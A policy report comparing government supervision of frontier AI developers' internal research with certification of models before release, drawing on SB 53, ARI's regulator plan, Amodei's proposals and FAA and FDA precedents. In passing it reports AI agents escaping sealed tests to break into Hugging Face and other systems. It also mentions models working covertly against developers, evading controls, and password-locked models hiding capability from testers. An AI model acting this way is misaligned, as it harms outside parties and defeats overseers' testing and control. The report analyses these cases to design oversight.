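# Overseeing AI developers' research or certifying their models before release

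## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They are large systems that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train such models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Governments are concerned about severe dangers from these models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists destructive cyberattacks, mass disinformation, models that evade human control, and help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons.

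A government that wants to reduce these dangers can supervise how developers build, test and use models internally (research oversight). It can also require developers to get each model approved before outsiders have access to it (release certification). A country could adopt both policies or neither.

### One model, from plan to update

Before training a new model, a developer has to decide whether it is ready to begin. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the start of its next training run from November to January. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the company wanted time to improve its alignment work (making a model behave as its developer intends) and to protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run.

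Pretraining comes next. The model learns to predict the next word or word-fragment across a body of text close to the size of the internet. In post-training, the developer then shows the model examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that pretraining once took roughly 99 percent of the computing used in training, and that by mid-2025 observers put post-training at 10 to 20 percent and rising. A model can therefore gain much of its ability late in training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved sharply in mathematics and coding because of reinforcement learning and longer "thinking" over each question, not because of a vastly bigger pretraining run.

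The developer next runs evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Around this time it also begins internal deployment, in which staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successors. Some models may never be released. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A company can keep using such a model internally without releasing it, so certification before release would not apply.

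If the developer goes ahead, it usually starts with a limited preview for chosen organisations. It then releases the model generally, either through its own servers or as an open-weight model that anyone can download. After release, the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools, or gives it more computing time per question. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that extra computing time alone reliably improves performance on many tasks.

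| Stage | Research oversight | Release certification |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Supervisors can demand a risk assessment or better security before training starts | No role |
| Pretraining and post-training | Supervisors inspect methods, security and incidents | No role yet, though the certifier may later ask how the training went |
| Testing | Supervisors examine which tests the developer chose and how it acted on bad results | The published standard shapes what the developer tests |
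| Internal deployment | Supervisors can limit what the model does, including work on its successors | No role |
| Limited preview | Supervision of the developer continues | The developer needs approval before the first outside user gets access |
| General release | Supervision continues | The developer needs approval for the wider audience, if the preview approval did not cover it |
| Updates | Supervisors follow the work behind the update | The developer needs a new approval if the change is large enough |

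The preview row counts as a release because release here means making a model available to users outside the developer, fully or to a limited group. The last row is harder to settle, since a certification law has to specify how much change turns an approved model into a new one. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026 would require government review before a model's initial release and again after "substantial modifications", according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The threshold for a new review has to be high enough that routine patches don't need one, but low enough that a developer can't certify a weak model and strengthen it afterwards.

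### The two approaches and their neighbours

Research oversight is government supervision of a frontier developer's internal research, training, testing and internal use of models. It covers the developer's conduct for as long as the company does frontier work. Depending on their legal powers, supervisors might read unpublished test results, interview staff, place an examiner inside the company or stop a training run.

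Under release certification, a developer may offer a model to outside users only after an authorised body has found that the model meets a standard. Each certification covers one model at one point in time, and the body enforces the standard mainly by refusing to certify.

Both approaches can use the same information. Under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, developers would give the National Security Agency access to the model and information about its training and safety tests. This is still a certification bill, because the agency would use that information to decide whether the model could be released and with what changes. A supervisor of research would use it to decide whether the work should continue as it is. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deployment and "potentially" for development too. A licence to train a model is a form of research oversight, and about the strictest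 one.

Whom a law covers is a separate question from what it requires. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, almost certainly fell below that threshold. They prefer entity-based regulation, which covers companies based on features such as their yearly spending on AI research. They also think the rules should often address a developer's procedures and activities, which comes close to research oversight, but they do not specify the requirements. A legislature could combine coverage and requirements differently, for example by requiring certification only for models from the biggest spenders, or by supervising research only where a training run passes a computing threshold.

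Rules on uses, by contrast, govern whoever puts a model to work, such as a bank that screens loan applications with it. Advocates say these rules leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the compliance costs deter customers from adopting AI and so burden developers indirectly. The bigger limitation for this report's question is that rules on customers' uses do not cover a model that only its developer is using.

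Liability applies after harm, when a court orders the company to pay, but the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. SB 1047 would have combined liability with advance duties. Developers would have submitted safety plans, and the state attorney general could have sought damages when a failure of reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise argues that regulation should add to existing liability, and that obeying the regulation should not shield a company from claims, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi agrees, arguing that liability alone does not give developers the right incentives.

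### Four meanings of "regulating safety research"

Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI models rather than to make the models more capable. People who argue over whether governments should regulate safety research often have different policies in mind.

A government can require developers to do the research, such as testing for dangerous abilities or assessing a model's risks before training it. This can make a hurried company do work it would otherwise skip, but it is much harder to legislate how well the company does it.

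A government can require developers to disclose what they find. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of roughly this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators can also ask developers directly. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, suggests that Congress question company staff under oath about whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. A rule that requires only disclosure lets developers decide how much research to do, and a company that runs no tests has nothing to disclose.

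A third policy, called research oversight in this report, is to supervise the wider research that safety work is part of. The argument for this breadth is that a safety team may find a flaw, but whether anyone acts on it depends on schedules, security and decisions about the next training run, which are handled outside the team. Ball and Ramakrishnan give two examples of activities that no inspection of a model's properties would cover: how a developer handles secret new algorithms, and whether it watches for insiders who sabotage its safety-critical systems. Research oversight will normally include duties to test and to disclose, because supervisors need test results and disclosures to review.

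Finally, a government can restrict some research, usually work that makes models more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. Milder restrictions would only make a developer wait before using a new model to improve later ones. But restrictions can also cover safety research, since finding out whether a model can do something terrible sometimes requires getting it to do so. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had a drug-discovery system search for the most toxic molecules. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. That experiment could fall under both a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities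 and a law forbidding dangerous research.

So a person can favour compulsory testing and oppose any ban, or accept disclosure and still not want an official in the laboratory.

### The two arguments

The main argument for research oversight has four premises.

R1. Serious harm can occur before a model's release.

R2. Tests of a finished model cannot, alone, establish that it is safe.

R3. A regulator can obtain information about a developer's research and can use it to reduce the danger.

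R4. The cost is bearable.

Therefore governments should supervise frontier developers' research.

Either R1 or R2 alone would be enough reason to want oversight. Even if all serious harm came after release, a regulator might need to know how a developer trained a model in order to judge it. And a model could do damage before anyone outside the developer had tested it, even if the tests were perfect. The obvious case to examine on this last point is the Hugging Face hacks of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a platform that hosts AI models.

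The argument, however, needs both R3 and R4. R3 contains two claims, since an agency may get the documents but lack the people to understand them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating developers, concede that the government is short of technical expertise. They think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and a regulator can work toward that before it knows enough to give good orders.

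On R4, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, has attacked Amodei's proposed laws as "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his reason, which is that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. This objection is strong against a law that covers every developer but much weaker against one that covers only the five to ten biggest spenders, although another rule would then have to address the dangers of small, downloadable models.

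The main argument for release certification also has four premises.

C1. Release is the only way in which a model reaches most people.

C2. An authorised body can test a finished model against a published standard.

C3. Research stays free.

C4. One rule binds every seller.

Therefore governments should require certification before release.

C1 does not contradict R1. Most people may encounter a model only after its release, even if a few models do serious harm before then. The important question is how far that early harm spreads, because a cyberattack launched from inside a laboratory can harm people who have never used the model.

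C2 and R2 can both be true as well. For example, a car can pass a published crash test without being shown to be safe on every road. The disagreement is over how much a regulator can infer from a pass about a model's behaviour in use. Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and escape detection, but they still recommend assessing models before deployment.

C3 presents freedom of research as an advantage, but it is one only to the extent that the research is harmless to outsiders. Someone who accepts R1 will see the same freedom as a gap. C3 also omits the drawback of delay. The argument for certification has no counterpart to R4 and should have one, because a model does its intended users no good while it awaits approval.

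C4 holds only within the rule-maker's territory. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states might measure the same model differently, so that one state's law covers it and another's does not. C4 is much more likely to hold for a national law, though such a law would still not bind a developer who releases a model only abroad.

The premises are mostly compatible, so a government could accept both arguments and adopt both approaches. It could also reject both. Someone who doubts both that any agency can use research information well (R3) and that a published standard would track danger (the relevant sense of C2) would rely instead on liability and rules on how AI is used.

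### Where matters stood in early December 2026

At the start of December 2026, United States federal law required neither approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had created a review of models before release that Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls "voluntary in form". Developers were asking for stronger measures. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined binding legislation that would cover both research and release, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The administration preferred voluntary commitments. After a meeting on 3 December with companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, the White House said that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials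 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Legislation had largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected that to change once Democrats took control of both houses of Congress in January. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House, where overriding a veto takes 290 votes, and 56 in the Senate, where it takes 67.

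## What overseeing a developer's research means

Research oversight ranges from a duty to publish a safety policy to a ban on the research itself, and most American proposals of 2026 combine several instruments from that range. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is already law and relies mainly on disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) went further in August 2026 with a blueprint for a federal regulator, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Amodei's proposed legislation of 30 November is based on five principles, which Mynavi News describes as follows:

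1. Developers assess risks before they start training a frontier model and before they start using it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or an outside body that the government approves, tests and audits the models. Officials can block release, training or internal use if a model poses an unacceptable risk to society.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
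4. Developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Officials can stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards fall short of the standard for its level of capability.

Three of these, the risk assessments, the audits and the capability standards, apply to release as well as research.

### Which developers the rules reach

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based regulation, which would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Such regulation has precedents in American financial services and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

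The usual alternative is to set a threshold for the computing used to train a model. Legislators would then have to decide whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training data, and whether to count the repeated part of a run twice if the run fails and the developer restarts it from an earlier checkpoint. They would also have to decide whether the law covers a successor trained below the threshold, using a more efficient design that a model above the threshold helped discover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but they expect states to answer them differently and developers to keep their models just under the threshold. The question about successors matters most for research oversight, because the law could stop covering a company's newest models just as AI took over more of the work of building them.

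A spending trigger avoids these questions, though accountants would still have to decide which costs count as AI research. It also applies early. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main task for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and a law that applied only once a model had a dangerous property would come too late to do that.

The 2026 proposals mix the two kinds of trigger. ARI would cover a developer that has at least begun training a model with 10^26 computing operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A developer that spent enough but reached the frontier with less computing would not be covered until the regulator lowered the computing threshold. ARI would therefore have the regulator review that threshold on a fixed cycle. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* to cover models by their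 capabilities and to add revenue and spending thresholds that take in very large developers.

### Published policies and reports

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out the dangers the developer tests for, the results that would make it act, and what it would then do. SB 53 requires one from large frontier developers. As signed in September 2025, the act also contains three duties about internal use. The framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The developer must review its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house, as well as when deciding whether to release it. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another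 reasonable schedule it chooses. The act does not require the developer to wait for an official's consent.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, Singer and colleagues (2026) explain why it takes this light touch. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but delay may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is therefore meant to produce evidence for later laws. Because companies hold much of the expertise, they design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. Much depends on how California implements the act: which companies it includes, how detailed the frameworks have to be, and how officials sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a first step, and think California will also need a stronger supply of evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and some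 response to recursive self-improvement.

The obvious weakness is that the developer writes its own rules. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it had already adopted voluntarily. In his reading, the compliance framework is for the law and the Responsible Scaling Policy is "for real". ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework in five areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator could later change the technical details but could not accept a lower margin of safety. Examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but ARI would always require the government itself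 to judge whether a framework is good enough.

A framework is a general policy, whereas a risk assessment concerns one model at one moment. Before training, there is no model to test, so the assessment has to rely on what earlier models did, how the developer plans to train the new one, and how well the developer protects its computers. Before internal deployment, the developer can test the model itself. Thezvi supports compulsory assessments and wants independent auditors to check them, and he credits the voluntary ones with revealing embarrassing and alarming things about the companies that wrote them. But he doesn't know how a law could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

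Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal what a scheduled document leaves out. ARI's plan would require developers to report safety incidents promptly and would legally protect employees who disclose violations. Either kind of disclosure could prompt a special examination. A recent case at OpenAI shows why employees might want protection. The company fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the firings may discourage others from talking to outsiders, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds. A statute that protected only disclosures to the government might not have helped these researchers.

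Under ARI, developers would also file confidential reports on how far AI has taken over their research, every quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change. The design comes from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings would give quantities an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a human examined. Developers' own estimates, such as hours of researcher time saved, would only supplement these.

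A study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports ARI's low opinion of such estimates. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. On Anthropic's benchmark index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

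But the same study suggests that a filing on autonomous work, ARI's preferred measure, could show a small number even when AI is already responsible for most of the acceleration. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, although Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, not an autonomous worker. A regulator would therefore need to ask about assisted work too.

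### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can follow up on matters that no form covers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave these evaluators three jobs: to check that a developer keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The analogy is imperfect because bank supervisors work for the state, whereas the evaluators of 2026 are private organisations that the developers invited in.

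Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

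SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviews one chapter of Anthropic's risk report, has less freedom because it needs the company's approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

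OpenAI's arrangement is newer and narrower. Sam Altman, its chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, whose tasks thezvi describes:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developer, whether models have tried it, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
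- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, chiefly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained versions of models. That is much more access than an outside tester normally gets, but well short of an employee's. Thezvi notes that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's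 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams.

The more serious complaint is about which tasks were chosen. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether the developer keeps its own safety commitments, which is the job Amodei listed first. Apollo's questions are good, and the agreements may lead to broader access later. But a company that chooses the questions can keep its worst problem out of the inquiry, even if the evaluator answers honestly.

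Even generous access does not let the public check an evaluator's conclusions. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from METR's study of the company's pace, which was separate from the embedded programme. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable ground for withholding the details from the public, but a poor one for withholding them from a regulator that can keep secrets.

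ARI would therefore have federal employees examine developers at first, with a standing team like the one the Federal Reserve keeps for the largest banks. Private examiners would join only once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. Developers would pay them through a fund that the regulator runs. Examiners would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules address Accenture's business ties, but they also require the government to recruit the experts itself.

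### Waiting before using a new model

A waiting period regulates the pace of research. Amodei would forbid a developer to use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, and would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes his reasoning in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Developers have long used AI for mundane jobs such as filtering data, but a model might one day build its successor, which builds the next, with no human involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks that would be dangerous, and he offers the wait as a way to draw a line between the two extremes. It would give human researchers time to study each model before it helped to make another.

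Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News, staff can still use the model for security and safety research during that time if the company has found it safe to use internally.

Häggström, a critic who wants developers to stop altogether, finds the trial absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from ones that nobody can control, six waits of 14 days would postpone the danger by only 84 days. The same arithmetic gives a delay of 360 to 540 days for the wait that Amodei wants legislators to impose. Both figures assume that all other progress stops during each wait, which it would not.

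Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so successive models came roughly one to two months apart. A 14-day wait fits within that interval. A wait of 60 to 90 days is as long as the interval or longer, so a new model would often have little or no part in building its immediate successor, though older models could keep helping. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted by Common Dreams, says that nothing in Amodei's proposals would prevent a dramatic acceleration.

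The rule also needs a test for "significantly greater" capability. A developer that released many small improvements might never trigger the wait unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

### Stopping a training run, or forbidding it

Officials could stop work under both ARI's plan and Amodei's, but on different grounds. ARI's plan would give named senior officials an emergency power to halt development, internal deployment or release, or to recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each developer's framework would already have to state the conditions for stopping. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard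 was adequate, work would halt until they settled the dispute.

Under Amodei's capability standards, officials could stop training without an emergency if a model reached a certain level of ability but lacked the safeguards required at that level. This is easier to apply than a test of imminent harm, which may be impossible to prove for a model that has not yet done anything. But it works only if someone has written good standards in advance. The emergency power complements the standards by covering dangers they missed.

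Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will fight for either measure. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have barred the government from blocking models except in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. This is evidence about Anthropic's sincerity but doesn't show whether the proposal is good.

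The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, is at the strict end. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellect and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, also writing in Common Dreams, make an argument that helps explain the appeal of a ban. They say that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so approval would merely give risky work official backing.

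If they are right, though, the permanent ban has a similar difficulty, because officials would have to recognise a superintelligent model, preferably before a developer had finished making it. The temporary pause is simpler to administer because it applies to advanced development in general. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he expects authoritarian states to continue development and thinks developers can build AI safely. A supporter of the bill can agree that those states would continue and still reject his confidence about safety.

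### Two hard cases

Research oversight covers a developer's tests even when the agents being tested reach outside systems. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's Claude models also got from supposedly sealed tests into other organisations' systems. Although the damage happens on someone else's computers, such a test is still internal because the developer is running the models for its own purposes and the victims are not its users. Release certification therefore does not cover it. Ordinary law can also apply. California has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro.

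A carelessly drafted law could still fail to cover the test. SB 53 calls for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" internally, and a test of a few days may not count as extensive. Amodei's assessments come at the start of training and the start of internal use, and a developer might claim that a test is neither. Legislators can prevent this by explicitly covering tests, at least those in which a model has tools that could reach the internet.

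The other case is a model that writes most of a company's code but is never sold. Anthropic's three unreleased models come close, since The Indian Express reports that they were behind much of the acceleration METR found. Such a model is in internal deployment, so oversight applies however long the company keeps it private. If the company sold nothing, a trigger based on revenue could fail to cover it, but one based on research spending would still work.

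Deciding which of the model's work counts as research is harder. Code that trains a successor plainly counts and payroll software plainly does not, but a great deal of other software makes researchers faster without being about AI. For example, Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has been using Claude to replace outside software with its own for security reasons. Under the company's 14-day trial, a new model could do that work immediately as security research, even if the same software then helped to train the next model. A supervisor could reasonably leave payroll software alone, but would have to inspect the code that runs the training computers, whatever purpose the developer gave for it.

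## What certifying a model before release means

A certification law governs the moment when outsiders first get to use a model. To write one, legislators have to settle eight things:

1. Which models the law covers.
2. The standard, meaning the results that count as a pass.
3. The tester, which could be an agency, a private firm, or the developer under observation.
4. The decision-maker, which need not be the tester.
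5. The deadline for a decision, and what happens if the decision-maker misses it.
6. How a developer can appeal.
7. How much a developer can change an approved model before it needs a new approval.
8. Who can withdraw an approval, and on what grounds.

An agency's deadline for ruling on a model, and what happens if it misses that deadline, can determine whether a certification scheme works. The American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for certifying frontier models. If an agency's silence counts as approval, a short deadline favours the developer, but if it counts as refusal, an overworked or hostile agency can block a model by doing nothing.

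### Aircraft certification as a template

*Certified Safe* adapts type certification, the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs. It assigns certification to a hypothetical Federal AI Administration and divides a model's life into five phases, with gates that a developer cannot pass without the agency's approval.

In the planning phase, the developer talks informally with the agency and reports how much computing it expects to use. A model that will take more than 10^26 operations must go through certification, and the agency can also require it for a smaller model with an unusual design. The threshold was meant to spare the agency from reviewing harmless models, and no model had exceeded it in 2024. But this kind of threshold becomes less useful over time as smaller models grow more capable. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters,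 and by late 2023 a model with only 7 billion outperformed it.

Next the developer applies for permission to train. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials reviews the application, which must describe the model's design and training data, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict how well the model will perform at several checkpoints, saved versions from partway through training. The agency sets the required safeguards according to these predictions, so a developer that overestimates the model's performance pays for protection it doesn't need. If the estimate is too low, the developer risks being forced to pause.

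During training, the agency compares the checkpoints with the predictions. The board could stop the run if a model matched the best in the world only a third of the way through training and the developer expected it to keep improving substantially. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer write the documents on which the final decision will depend. The certification basis lists every requirement the model must meet, and the certification plan lists an experiment for each requirement. Writing them during training shortens the wait afterwards.

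Aviation has a large advantage in certification because its requirements are exact. A two-engine aircraft that has reached 400 feet after takeoff must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent. Emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for new designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Nobody has a comparable list for AI models. *Certified Safe* doesn't supply one, and identifies writing it as one of the problems that could make the whole scheme fail.

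Once training ends, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying in advance which ones, and may add private tests. A developer that fails a requirement can offer more evidence or plan a narrower deployment. It can also change the model, but then it has to repeat a large, representative share of the tests. If the model passes, the agency issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may offer the model, and any other deployment is illegal.

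After release come periodic tests, incident reports and inspections. The agency can fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Much of this is research oversight, including permission to train and the power to stop a training run. The deployment card also covers internal deployment, with lighter rules on issues such as bias when only trusted employees will use the model. *Certified Safe*, the fullest plan for certification available, allows that a first law might require only certification before release. But it generally advises regulating from early development onward, because certification before release does not stop thieves from taking the model or the developer from using it secretly.

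Certification also has to account for cheating. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI developer could get one model certified and then deploy another. It could also lock a model with a password so that the model seemed weak to anyone without the password. A certifier therefore has to establish that the model it tested is the one customers are using, which is much harder than reading an aircraft's serial number.

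### What the drug regulator does besides approve drugs

People who want certification often ask for "an FDA for AI". In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what that would involve. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product and then uses the results to decide what the firm may do next. President Biden's executive order on AI didn't meet this definition, because it made developers report certain test results but didn't require anyone to approve anything based on them.

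The two powers strengthen each other. The agency usually demands more evidence than the company would have wanted for itself, so the company tests more. A drug company also makes most of its profit from new products, so it will soon face the same officials again and has reason to keep their trust. This incentive would be unusually strong for frontier developers because they finish new models so often.

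The FDA does more than certify drugs. A company needs the agency's permission before it gives an experimental drug to human volunteers, and according to *Certified Safe*, reviewing each application takes up to 30 days. The FDA then sees the trial results at roughly the same time as the company. It inspects factories and can audit a company's data and systems. After approval it can order further trials, change the label or remove the drug from sale.

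The FDA decides whether research may continue when it rules on a human trial, and it supervises research when it inspects a company's laboratories and data. An AI agency that only tested finished models would therefore be much weaker than the FDA. The comparison supports research oversight at least as well as certification. It is imperfect for both, since drug trials expose volunteers, whereas an AI agent that escapes from a test can harm people who know nothing about the test.

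Carpenter and Ezell also set out the conditions that make drug approval workable and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The most important condition for defining certification is that the regulator can identify the product it regulates. A drug's molecule stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took it. But a developer or customer can change a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or adding software that lets it do more. Either change can alter the risks, so results from one version may not apply to the next.

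Another condition is that products that never reach the market are unlikely to hurt anyone. This is true of failed drugs, which mostly sit on a shelf. But an unreleased model is worth stealing and may be dangerous to the public if stolen. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator would also have to approve large training runs, or the data centres that hold the models.

Even the FDA has less control once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs the agency approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies but had completed 26 five years later. An AI certifier that approved a model on the promise of later testing could expect similar trouble, and most models would be obsolete long before five years had passed.

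The two scholars still don't rule out certification. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules could eventually create the missing conditions. They take no position on whether approval is the best policy, even for drugs. They also doubt that policymakers have to choose between approval and liability, since medicine has both.

### Who would hold the power

By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted some outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). They disagreed about who should be in charge.

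That month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American brokers under federal supervision. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would provide most of the funding, because the body would need large computers and would have to compete with them for staff.

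The body would pick a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier-class, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could deploy these models in the United States only if they passed. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own secret ones, so that developers could not train their models for the specific questions.

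This would be a review rather than certification until passing became compulsory. Hassabis gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests were ready. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission whom TechCentral quotes, says comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because members faced real consequences for non-compliance. Otherwise, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Their support is less significant if they liked the plan for its voluntary stage.

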